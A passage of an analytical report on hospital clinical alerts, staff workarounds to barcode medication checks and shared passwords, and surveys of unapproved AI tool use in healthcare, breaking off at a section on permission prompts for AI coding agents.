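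The trial took place in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. Between March 2018 and December 2019, the record system identified 6,030 patients from their blood tests and randomly assigned each to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared when anyone who could write orders opened the patient's chart. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the pop-up for 48 hours, and a link led to suggested tests. For patients in usual care, the software only recorded when the alert would have appeared.

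The alert changed care slightly. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual care group, and recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% with the alert and 63.0% without. But about the same share of patients died, needed dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen within 14 days (21.3% with the alert and 20.9% without). The number of deaths was also similar overall, but not in every hospital.

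| Hospitals | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

The result from the two non-teaching hospitals could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, which can turn up false patterns. Patients in the two groups also differed somewhat at the start, and adjusting for this reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58.

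There are also reasons to take the result seriously. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone. The usual care group's death rate matched the rate at the same two hospitals two years before the trial, so the alert group's higher rate is the unusual one.

The researchers could not explain the deaths. F. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, said "We don't have one clear culprit", according to Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). His team checked whether extra fluids, exposure to particular drugs, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts accounted for the deaths, and none did. They suggest that the alert may have distracted doctors from more important care or led them to do something unnecessary. Larger hospitals may also have had safeguards that caught the resulting mistakes.

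The hospitals' ethics boards had considered the alert so unlikely to affect patients that they let the researchers enroll patients without consent. Wilson and colleagues write that this assumption "proved incorrect", but elsewhere they describe the hospital differences as a hypothesis for further study, which fits the evidence better.

An outside safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but its analyses did not separate the results by hospital. A hospital group that monitors an AI assistant only through combined figures could likewise miss harm at one site, especially a small one.

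A later trial with more than 5,000 participants tested a more specific alert, which appeared when patients with kidney injury were taking drugs that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped more of those drugs and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. The subgroup result should be treated as cautiously as a bad one would be. Still, this alert pointed doctors to a particular drug to reconsider, while the earlier one mainly gave them a diagnosis.

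### Why weaker studies look more favorable

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear during prescribing. Randomized trials were less likely than studies with other designs to find that the alerts improved prescribing.

| Studies | Number | Found better prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts, randomized trials | 13 | 8 (62%) |
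| All alerts, before-and-after or time series | 56 | 50 (89%) |
| Interaction alerts, randomized trials | 3 | 2 |
| Interaction alerts, before-and-after or time series | 7 | 3 |

Some of the gap probably comes from changes unrelated to the alerts. Only 12 of the 56 weaker studies accounted for seasonal differences, for example by collecting data for a full year before and after the change. Hospitals may also be less likely to publish a project that failed. But the review counts a trial as unsuccessful if its result was not statistically significant, so a small trial could miss a real benefit. The two groups of studies also tested different alerts.

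The gap disappears for interaction alerts, though ten studies are too few to compare designs. The two successful randomized trials in that row are the ones in Philadelphia and the Netherlands. An ethics board stopped one of them, which the count alone doesn't show.

Kidney injury alerts provide a fairer comparison because the studies tested similar warnings. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomized studies found better patient outcomes, while three randomized trials suggested less benefit and possible harm in some groups. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which combined the results of such studies, found that the alerts were unlikely to reduce deaths by as much as 10%. It also linked the alerts to more dialysis, which could mean unnecessary treatment or treatment that patients would otherwise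 have missed.

Of the 69 studies of prescribing alerts that Bell and colleagues reviewed, only 11 measured what happened to patients. Seven of those reported a benefit, including the Dutch trial, which found shorter intensive care stays. Bell and colleagues conclude that better prescribing benefits patients, and encourage hospitals to keep investing in alerts. That conclusion is too confident given how few studies measured patient outcomes, and they themselves warn against assuming that better prescribing leads to better outcomes.

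Holbrook and colleagues were more cautious in their 2025 review, which found no significant improvement in outcomes that matter to patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did, although the plausible range ran from almost no effect to a fourfold increase. The odds of the harmful interactions that the alerts targeted were 14% lower, but the range ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the alerts could have had a worthwhile benefit or done moderate harm.

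Even where decision support improves care, the average effect is small. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* describes a 2020 analysis of 122 studies, most of them controlled, in which such systems raised the share of patients receiving the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, or about one more patient in every 17.

Studies of newer software have not yet closed this gap in the evidence. Ahmad Zuber, Che Roos and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, reviewed ten studies of rule-based and AI systems. The rule-based systems modestly improved prescribing but had no consistent effect on patients. The AI models often performed well on their developers' data, but few studies tested them on patients from elsewhere, so they need the same local testing as Epic's sepsis model.

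A hospital can run a small trial without much disruption. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a large health system's nine-month pilot of alerts about anticoagulant tablets, with prescribers randomly assigned. Only one prescriber asked to be left out. Incomplete data caused 16 false alerts out of 243, and the team found and fixed two faults in the alerts before a larger trial. A hospital could use the same method to test removing an alert or an AI agent's permission prompt.

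## How hospital staff work around restrictions

The Philadelphia trial recorded whether doctors reordered a blocked drug, but not what else they did to get their work done. Researchers have to watch staff and talk to them to learn that. They have studied one restriction closely this way, the barcode check that many hospitals require before a nurse gives a patient a drug.

### How a barcode check works

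The check should catch a wrong drug, dose, time or patient at the last moment, when nobody else is likely to notice. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe seven steps for the nurse:

1. Scan their own ID badge to open the system.
2. Collect the drugs from a supply area.
3. Compare the labels with the patient's electronic medication record.
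4. Scan the barcode on each drug.
5. Scan the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. Give the drugs.
7. Record that the patient has had them.

If a drug doesn't match the patient or the order, the software sounds or displays an alert. The nurse can then find the right drug or patient, or override the alert and give a reason. The nurse can also override the check when a barcode won't scan. A central database records every alert, override and administered dose.

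The fifth step works only if the wristband is on the patient who is about to receive the drug, and the software can't detect where the scanned barcode is.

### Fifteen workarounds in five hospitals

Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues studied a 470-bed teaching hospital in the Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. At two of the hospitals, they shadowed 31 nurses and made 62 structured observations. They also interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers, attended staff meetings, and joined an exercise in which staff at the Midwestern hospital listed ways the process could fail. They read a month of override logs from the four East Coast hospitals.

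Researchers found 15 types of workaround to barcode systems for giving medication. In seven, nurses skip a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband or looking at a high-risk drug before confirming it as the second nurse. In one, they do steps out of order, recording a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it. In the other seven, they change a step or add one. For example, a nurse who needs four tablets may scan one package four times instead of scanning all four, and so miss a similar-looking tablet of a different strength.

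According to the logs, nurses overrode the medication check for 10.3% of the 307,698 medications they recorded in December 2005. They overrode the patient check on 4.2% of the 142,203 occasions when they gave a patient one or more drugs. For more than three-quarters of the medication overrides, the recorded reason was only that the barcode would not scan, which doesn't show whether the label or the scanner was at fault. A missing or unreadable wristband accounted for about 60% of the patient overrides.

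A nurse who selects "wristband missing" leaves an accurate record that the check did not happen. Some other workarounds involve no override.

### A successful scan with no patient present

Some hospitals keep certain drugs in a refrigerator far from the patients. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn Sociologist Tackles Electronic Health Records, Cybersecurity and Passwords*, Koppel describes staff who copied patients' barcodes and carried several copies at a time to the refrigerator. Koppel and colleagues also found copies on carts, doorjambs, clipboards and scanners. Some nurses wore them on their sleeves like bangles.

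Suppose a nurse has taped copies of the barcodes for the patients in beds 4 and 5 to a cart. In the hallway, the nurse scans the copy for bed 4 and then an anticoagulant ordered for that patient. The two match, so the software records that the right patient is receiving the right drug. The nurse then mistakenly gives the tablet to the patient in bed 5.

No alert sounds, because both barcodes were correct. The log contains no override, and the entry looks the same as if the nurse had scanned the wristband at the bedside. If the patient in bed 5 starts to bleed, the doctor will find no anticoagulant in that patient's record and may look for another cause.

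A hospital that judges its wards by their override rates would therefore reward nurses for scanning copies of patients' wristbands. A ward where nurses honestly report missing wristbands would look careless compared with one where they scan copies from the cart. If managers pressured the first ward, its nurses could lower their rate by making copies too. A manager could look for copies on the carts, or search the log for patients in different rooms whose wristbands were apparently scanned within a few seconds of each other.

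Other workarounds leave a false record of the dose. A nurse may need to give 4 mg of morphine from a 10 mg syringe. Recording a partial dose takes extra steps, so some nurses leave the full 10 mg in the record. A doctor who relies on that record may wrongly conclude that the patient tolerated 10 mg.

An AI agent's log can likewise show an approval for a message that nobody read.

### What a stricter rule could change

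Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes and grouped them by source: technology, tasks, the organization, patients and the physical surroundings. An administrator considering stricter enforcement also needs to know which causes it would reduce, so the table sorts some of the main ones on that basis.

| Cause | Examples | Likely effect of a stricter rule or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty equipment | Dead batteries, lost wireless connection, torn labels, chewed wristbands | None on the fault, since a nurse can't scan an unreadable barcode |
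| Poor fit with the work | Carts too large for patients' rooms, refrigerated drugs, sleeping patients | Some, but following the rule takes time from other patients |
| Urgency | Emergencies, spoken orders that are not yet in the system | More scanning, at the risk of delaying treatment |
| Habit | Relying on the scanner instead of reading the label, treating the check as unimportant | Possibly useful, especially with training |

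A rule can help with faulty equipment if it applies to the people who supply the equipment. For example, a hospital could require its pharmacy to put a readable barcode on every dose. Koppel and colleagues describe some labels that were unreadable because somebody had covered the barcode with a sticker reminding nurses to scan it. In one hospital group, staff who had seen batteries fail began charging them continually. This wore the batteries out faster, and the hospitals had to replace them in every machine.

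Habit is hard to separate from the other causes of workarounds. A nurse may mute the scanner's alarm to avoid waking patients and then leave it muted all day. Koppel and colleagues linked one workaround, giving a drug without scanning it, to 19 of the 31 causes, so repairing the scanners might not stop the practice.

Koppel and his colleagues recommend making the procedure easier to follow and coaching staff instead of punishing them. The case for this is strong when a nurse has no way to comply, but the study did not compare coaching with punishment. Koppel has also said that workarounds are "almost always indications of an inefficient system, not a lazy provider". The study cannot support "almost always", because it did not measure how often each cause led to a workaround.

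*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, reports that interruptions, missing barcodes and poor fit with clinical work still undermine barcode checks.

### What observers saw in Norway

For *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (2021), Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues watched 44 nurses give 884 medications to 213 patients on two wards of a 700-bed Norwegian hospital. The nurses did not scan 29% of the medications or 20% of the wristbands. The hospital could not have learned this from its own records, because its system provided no override logs or scanning statistics.

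Of the 259 medications that nurses did not scan, 196 had no barcode, so telling the nurse at the bedside to scan more would have done little about most of the missed scans. Nurses on this hospital's wards stocked the carts and attached many of the labels themselves, usually on the shift before. Some kept expired labels to reuse instead of printing new ones.

On one of the two wards, nurses scanned 97% of the barcoded medications but only 71% of the wristbands. On the other, they scanned 86% of the medications and 90% of the wristbands. A hospital that tracked only medication scans would rank the first ward higher, although its nurses more often failed to scan wristbands. The scanners were wired to laptops on bulky carts, and nurses sometimes left the cart in the hallway when they went in to see the patient.

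When nurses did scan, the check stopped them from giving a wrong medication to 11 of the 213 patients. At the four East Coast hospitals in the American study, 23,828 mismatch alerts in one year apparently led staff to change what they were about to do.

Some of the Norwegian nurses said they were scanning because somebody was watching, so they probably skipped more scans when unobserved. The observers also spent only about 32 hours on the two wards and stopped when they no longer expected to learn anything new. That is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of deviation occur, but it gives only a rough idea of how common they are, even elsewhere in the same hospital.

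The reported frequency of workarounds also depends on what researchers count. The American logs captured only overrides, while the Norwegian observers counted any departure from hospital policy. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013), a review of earlier research, sometimes had to use the reason for an action to decide whether it was a workaround. For example, it counted a failure to check a patient's ID band if the nurse was trying to save time. An observer who sees a nurse skip this check may not know whether the nurse was saving time or forgot.

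### Whether workarounds lead to medication errors

Neither of these studies measured whether workarounds led to errors. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, measured this by observing 5,793 medication administrations to 1,230 patients in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew someone was watching them but not exactly what the observer was recording.

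Staff used workarounds in about two-thirds of medication administrations. The most common was not scanning at all, followed by not scanning a patient who had no wristband. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high with a workaround (plausible range 2.5 to 3.8), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

It is less clear that the workarounds caused the errors. In 78% of the errors, the patient did not receive a drug that a doctor had ordered. A barcode check mainly prevents nurses from giving the wrong drug, and only 8% of the errors involved a drug that nobody had ordered. An overworked nurse might skip scans and forget doses without one causing the other. A drug missing from the cart could also disrupt the round and cause a missed dose, as happened to 25 patients in Norway.

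Workload does seem to matter. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) analyzed the same observations to see when nurses used workarounds.

| Circumstances | Administrations observed | With a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer patients per nurse | 3,167 | 45% |
| Six or more patients per nurse | 2,626 | 85% |
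| Morning round (6 to 10 a.m.) | 3,284 | 54% |
| Evening round (6 to 10 p.m.) | 1,307 | 94% |

The adjusted odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when nurses had six or more patients each. Nurses with more than two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer ones, so inexperience does not explain the workarounds well.

But the staffing comparison is partly a comparison between hospitals, because two of the four averaged four or five patients per nurse and the other two averaged six or seven. Each hospital also had different barcode software, which could explain some of the difference. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest having pharmacy technicians do the medication rounds and testing the change in a randomized trial or an interrupted time series. If workarounds and errors both fell, a hospital would have much better evidence about how to prevent them.

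### Shared passwords

A copied barcode can hide which patient received a drug, and a shared password hides which staff member used the record. If an intern orders a drug from a senior doctor's account, the software applies the senior doctor's permissions and logs the order under the senior doctor's name, so anyone who later investigates will start with the wrong person.

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed Israeli medical staff and students online for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017). Of the 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) had been given a colleague's password at least once, including all 45 residents but only 38 of the 66 nurses.

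The true share could be much lower, since the survey reached about 2,500 people through email and Facebook and most did not respond. If none of the people who did not respond had ever been given a password, the share would be about 9%. The survey also asked about people's whole careers, so a senior doctor may have been remembering something that happened during training.

Asked why they shared passwords, 83% of interns said they had needed the system for their work but had no account, and 69% said their own permissions were too limited. Students often had no account either, because in Israeli medical schools they may change departments every week and registration is slow. In these cases the access restriction gave people a reason to share passwords, and the hospital lost track of who was using the record.

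Hassidim and colleagues warn that stricter login methods could make this worse. Staff could leave a smart card in the computer for others to use, and they might go back to paper if they had to use a fingerprint reader. Hassidim and colleagues propose letting each user exceed their normal permissions for a single action, with an automatic notice to a senior doctor or security officer. The log would then show who acted and that the action was exceptional. They did not test the proposal in this study, and it would work only if somebody reviewed the notices.

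Watching staff is a poor way to measure password sharing because they can easily avoid it while being watched. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021) reports no observed cases, and most of the staff interviewed denied doing it. But five members of the hospital's support team said it happened. One physician could imagine a busy colleague saying "Just fix it, I'm busy" when answering a request by phone.

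In other hospitals, staff work around restrictions openly. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* (2025) describes two small Swedish hospitals where staff stuck passwords above their computers, wrote one on the wall of a consultation room, and left the patient registration system logged in for everyone to use. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) argues that such practices are so common that people often stop noticing them, and recommends interviewing and shadowing clinicians as well as studying the access rules.

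Shared accounts would also let staff bypass the role settings on an AI assistant. If a hospital lets doctors but not nurses place orders through the assistant, a nurse using a doctor's open session could still place one in the doctor's name. Before restricting a capability, the hospital should check that new and temporary staff can get their own accounts on their first day. Otherwise they may borrow an account or use an unapproved AI tool.

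### Workarounds that keep patients safe

Some workarounds preserve the check the procedure was designed to provide. Lichtner and Dowding (2022), in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, suggest judging a workaround by whether the nurse still confirms that the barcode belongs to this patient, the right record is open, the drug matches the order, and the nurse is dealing with one patient at a time.

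By this standard, scanning a wristband that is not on the patient's wrist can be acceptable. If a wristband has come off, the nurse can ask the patient's name and date of birth, compare the answers with the wristband, and then scan it. A nurse who scans the same loose wristband in the hallway without asking has removed the first check. The log would look the same in both cases, and an observer could tell them apart only if close enough to hear the conversation.

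Following the procedure exactly can also harm a patient when the record is wrong. Suppose a doctor enters a heart drug in the wrong patient's record. When the nurse scans the wristband and the drug, the software finds a match because it checks the drug against the mistaken order. A nurse who knows the patient may realize the order makes no sense and withhold the drug. Lichtner and Dowding cite a nurse in an earlier study who described recognizing mistaken orders this way. They worry that nurses who trust the scanner too much will stop questioning the order.

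Their paper is conceptual, so it does not show how often workarounds protect patients. Koppel and colleagues also accept that a workaround can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and give the example of a nurse who gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan. A hospital can allow for such cases by letting nurses record why they departed from the procedure and making it easy to hold off giving a drug while they call the doctor.

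Someone who approves an AI agent's orders needs the same freedom to stop and ask. If the agent has opened the wrong patient's record, the name, drug and dose on the permission prompt may still be consistent, so only a person who knows which patient the order was for is likely to notice the mistake.

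## Surveys of unapproved AI use in hospitals

Most of the evidence about unapproved AI use comes from asking people, because a doctor typing a question into a chatbot on their own phone is much harder to observe than a nurse scanning a copied barcode on the ward. Some respondents won't admit to breaking a rule, and others don't know they have broken one.

### The Wolters Kluwer survey

In December 2025, CITE Research surveyed 518 people in US hospitals and health systems for Wolters Kluwer Health, a medical information company. The sample consisted of 256 providers and 262 administrators, and 17% of respondents had used an unauthorized AI tool at work (Wolters Kluwer, *Shadow AI*, 2026). Forty percent had encountered one (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

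About one in ten said they had used an unauthorized tool for direct patient care. It is unclear from the company's announcement whether this means one in ten of all respondents (about 52 people) or of the roughly 88 who had used an unauthorized tool for any purpose (about nine).

Among those who had used unauthorized tools, 45% said their main reason was a faster workflow, and 24% said the tools worked better than the approved ones. Curiosity or experimentation was the reason for 26% of the providers but only 10% of the administrators. These groups were small, so a few different answers could change the percentages noticeably. Inexperience does not seem to be the cause, since only 14% of providers with less than five years in practice had used an unauthorized tool.

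Administrators were much more likely than providers to help develop AI policy (30% vs. 9%), but less likely to know the main policies (17% vs. 29%). Most people in both groups did not know them, which makes the headline figures less certain, because a doctor who has never seen the policy may not know whether a tool is authorized.

Wolters Kluwer sells an approved alternative, UpToDate Enterprise, and promotes it on the same page as the survey results. The company benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved tools. Its figures may still be accurate, but this is a good reason to compare them with surveys by people who have nothing to sell.

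### What other surveys measured

Two independent surveys asked general practitioners (GPs) in the UK about their use of AI. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25% of 1,005 GPs had used generative AI in their clinical work by January 2025. That summer, the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, the GPs' professional body, surveyed 2,108 GPs. Fisher (2025), in *AI*, reports that 28% used AI: 13% used tools their practice supplied, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both.

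By that count, 15% of GPs used at least one tool they had found for themselves, which is close to Wolters Kluwer's 17%. Some of these tools may have been approved, since many GPs are partners in their own practice and may be the people who would approve them. Blease and colleagues and RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* report that both sets of questions were part of a regular survey, which probably attracted fewer AI enthusiasts than a survey about AI alone would have.

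In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure at a hospital in Atlanta. They emailed a survey to all 70 clinicians on its general inpatient team, and 54 replied. Two-thirds used AI in clinical work, although the hospital had not endorsed any tool. Most used OpenEvidence, a free service for US medical professionals, and only four named ChatGPT. The response rate was good, but the survey covered only one team in one hospital. Most users used AI for no more than a quarter of the relevant tasks.

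The highest figures come from surveys of organizations and their leaders. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Imprivata, and *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 151 healthcare leaders.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
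| Wolters Kluwer | 518 US providers and administrators | Had used an unauthorized AI tool | 17% |
| Fisher | 2,108 UK GPs | Used an AI tool they had obtained themselves | 15% |
| Blease and colleagues | 1,005 UK GPs | Had ever used generative AI in clinical practice, approved or not | 25% |
| Bagla and colleagues | 54 clinicians at one US hospital | Used AI in clinical work when the hospital endorsed none | 67% |
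| Gliadkovskaya | Healthcare organizations | Deployed AI without formal IT approval at least sometimes | Nearly three-quarters |
| Pogorelec | 151 healthcare leaders | Had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT's knowledge | 70% |

The last two rows are weak evidence of how many staff use unapproved tools, because a hospital with 5,000 employees would count even if a leader had found only a single case.

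The figures also go out of date quickly. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that the share of doctors who had never used AI at work fell from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. A survey from early 2025 may be a poor guide to current use, approved or unapproved.

Self-reported rates may also be too low. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people across many kinds of work, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. People who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it in a survey, even an anonymous one.

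### Three explanations with different remedies

Staff may turn to an outside tool because the hospital has banned the one they want, because it has approved nothing for the task, or because the approved tool is worse. If a ban is the cause, the hospital should check whether the reasons for the ban still hold and offer a way to request exceptions. If there is no approved tool, it could provide one. If the approved tool is worse, the hospital has to improve or replace it, since buying more licenses won't help.

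In Blease and colleagues' survey of 1,005 UK GPs, 249 had used generative AI, but only 35 said their employer had prohibited it in the previous year, so bans cannot explain most of the use. GPs under a ban were more likely to have used AI than the rest. The published test result implies that roughly 15 of the 35 had used it, compared with about nine if their rate of use had matched that of other GPs.

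The survey counted GPs who had ever used AI, so some of the 15 may have stopped when the ban arrived. Employers may also have introduced bans because they noticed staff using AI. The results therefore do not show that the bans encouraged use.

The lack of an approved tool fits more of the evidence. The Atlanta hospital had none, and *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 357 physicians' written answers. They described using ChatGPT, mostly through personal accounts, to suggest rare diagnoses and to turn radiology reports into letters patients could understand. The survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it cannot show how common this was. The answers also date from the winter of 2023–24, when hospitals had fewer approved tools to offer.

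Under European law, software intended for diagnosis or treatment must pass an assessment as a medical device, and Petersson and colleagues note that ChatGPT had not. A Swedish hospital therefore could not solve the problem of unapproved use just by approving ChatGPT. It could approve a general chatbot for some administrative work, but it would need a certified product for diagnosis.

There is less evidence that approved tools are worse, mainly the 24% in the Wolters Kluwer survey who preferred the outside tool's functions. In another survey, of 1,000 US physicians, 67% used AI daily. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* reports that doctors are dissatisfied with how employers handle AI, but this could be for any of the three reasons.

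The most common answer in the Wolters Kluwer survey, a faster workflow, is similarly ambiguous. An outside tool could be faster because the hospital's alternative is forbidden, missing or clumsy. To choose a remedy, a hospital should ask staff which task they used the tool for, whether they had tried an approved tool for it, and what went wrong.

Some staff use unapproved AI simply because they are curious, and they may only need a safe place to experiment. Others may not understand the risk. In Blease and colleagues' survey, 95% of GPs had received no training from their employer on generative AI. Employees of the Dutch city of Eindhoven put personal data into public AI tools, which *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributed to ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

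### Use before and after a restriction

No hospital appears to have published a study comparing outside AI use before and after it banned such use or introduced an approved tool. The nearest evidence is Netskope's *Threat Labs Report Healthcare 2026* (2026), which uses network records from some of the security company's healthcare customers. The table shows what kind of account AI users had at the start and end of the period. The last row is the sum of the first and third.

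| Accounts used | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 82% | 32% |
| Organization-managed only | 12% | 56% |
| Both | 5% | 10% |
| Any personal account | 87% | 42% |

IT Brief New Zealand, citing Netskope's data, reports that 43% of healthcare workers still used personal accounts. The two figures agree, apart from rounding, if personal users include people who used both kinds of account.

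The number of people using personal accounts probably fell by less than the percentages suggest, because Netskope reports that AI use in healthcare kept growing strongly over the year. In a hospital that went from 100 AI users to 200, for example, the same percentages would mean that the number with personal accounts fell only from 87 to 84.

Network records also miss a doctor who uses a phone on a mobile connection. If a hospital blocked ChatGPT and every user switched to their phone, the block would look completely successful in the records. Netskope's customers were blocking some AI apps while introducing approved ones, and there was no comparison group, so the figures can't separate the two effects. The share of people using both kinds of account doubled, which suggests that the approved tool didn't do everything some staff wanted.

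Some hospitals have built their own chatbots on the assumption that staff will use AI anyway. According to Becker's *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT*, the 52-hospital US system Providence built one because it did not want a ban to drive employees to personal computers. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital that launched its own in November 2023, as consumer tools were spreading. These decisions were reasonable, but they don't show what a ban would have done.

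Evidence from other sectors also lacks a before-and-after comparison. BBC News' *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use* reports that the British law firm Hill Dickinson counted more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT in a week in early 2025 and told staff by email that it would allow access only on request. The Law Gazette reports that the firm denied this was a ban and had been granting requests. It also dates the policy to the previous September, so the firm already had a written policy when the hits occurred. Both reports appeared too soon after the email to show whether enforcement reduced use.

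*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) mentions that the bank JPMorgan also blocked ChatGPT. The study compared workers under different kinds of employer policy and found little evidence of strong differences in how they used ChatGPT. But it compared them at only one point in time, so it can't show what each workplace was like before its policy.

National restrictions offer a rougher comparison. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used software trained to recognize abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, and found more ChatGPT use in scientific papers from countries where it was prohibited. Scientists there may have needed more help with English, and a hospital can discipline a nurse for using a chatbot more easily than a country can discipline a researcher.

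Fisher reports that some regional health boards in England forbid GP surgeries to use AI tools, while others encourage surgeries to test them. Researchers might get better evidence by surveying GPs in both kinds of area before and after a board changes its rule.

### What the organization can no longer see or correct

When work moves to personal accounts, the organization loses its logs, some of its ability to review the work, reports of incidents, control of its data, and often the chance to correct errors. Several of these losses occurred in Victoria, Australia, when a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for a court deciding on a young child's care. OVIC, the state's privacy regulator, describes what followed in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

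The report said that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but it later cited the same doll as evidence that the parents provided suitable toys. The worker's manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, a lawyer for the department noticed the unusual language, and the department replaced the report. A manager who knew that a chatbot had helped write it might have read it more skeptically.

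The department could not determine what information had left its systems. It could tell from its browsing logs that someone had visited ChatGPT, but not what they typed or what came back. The worker denied entering personal information, but OVIC concluded that the worker probably had, partly because colleagues described seeing client names entered into ChatGPT.

Other errors were just as hard to correct. The department reviewed a year of the unit's cases and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. Without logs, reviewers had to rely on clues such as odd phrasing, so they would miss a document that someone had edited well. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, and the department had given them no specific training or guidance.

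An approved tool lets an organization look for misuse directly. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* examined 30,503 chat threads from a hospital's own chatbot. Non-clinicians started 98% of the threads, but 5.9% of the interactions involved clinical decisions. The hospital can count and investigate those conversations and train the people involved, which it could not do if staff had used personal accounts.

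In September 2024, an AI note-taking tool joined a Canadian hospital's online meeting and recorded physicians discussing seven patients. The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier but still had the meeting invitation on their personal calendar. It then emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript.

The hospital asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email, and 53 confirmed deleting it or said they had never received it. It also told the physician to ask the tool's maker, Otter.ai, to delete the recording, but he did not reply. In *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario advised the hospital to contact the company directly.

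The hospital learned of this breach only because the tool emailed the participants. A doctor who gets bad advice from a personal chatbot and notices in time has little reason to file an incident report, because that means admitting to a policy breach. Without a report, other doctors who ask the same question get no warning.

### Why a ban may still reduce harm

A ban can do more good than harm even if it drives some staff to personal accounts, provided enough of the others stop using the tools. OVIC ordered the Victorian department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection workers. Sean Morrison, the state's information commissioner, said that in some circumstances the privacy risks are "simply too great". The case for a ban is strong in child protection because the information is very sensitive, an error can affect a child's safety, and staff can write the reports without AI.

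Some staff also take the lack of approval seriously. Of the 18 clinicians in Atlanta who did not use AI, seven said one reason was that the hospital had not endorsed it or made it available. An explicit ban would probably discourage more people, especially those who were only curious. Staff who depend on the tool to finish their notes on time would have more reason to keep using it.

Critics of bans haven't measured how much shadow use a ban would leave either. A spokesperson for Britain's data protection regulator told BBC News that outlawing AI would drive staff to use it "under the radar". Petersson and colleagues argue from theories about professional autonomy that prohibition alone won't end shadow use. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) want hospitals to approve tools faster and earn public trust in them, but concede that even well-resourced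 hospitals struggle to keep up with new ones. They may all be right that some shadow use would continue under a ban, but hospitals need an estimate of the amount.

A ban also has to cover the route the data takes. After its breach, the Ontario hospital blocked AI note-takers on its own network. But the former physician had installed the tool on his personal device, and it entered the meeting through his calendar, so the block might not have stopped it. The regulator recommended requiring hosts to admit each participant to online meetings, which would have given the host a chance to refuse the tool.

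A hospital that introduces a ban could survey staff anonymously beforehand and again a few months later, asking about AI use on phones and home computers as well as hospital machines. It could also start the ban in half its departments and use the rest for comparison. The hospital could then estimate how much work had moved to personal accounts before deciding whether to disable a capability elsewhere.

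## Permission prompts and incidents with AI agents

Instead of banning a capability, an organization can require the assistant to ask permission before using it, but this is only useful if somebody reads the prompts. Most of the evidence on whether people read them comes from coding agents, which write and change software on a developer's computer and have millions of users.

### How a permission prompt works

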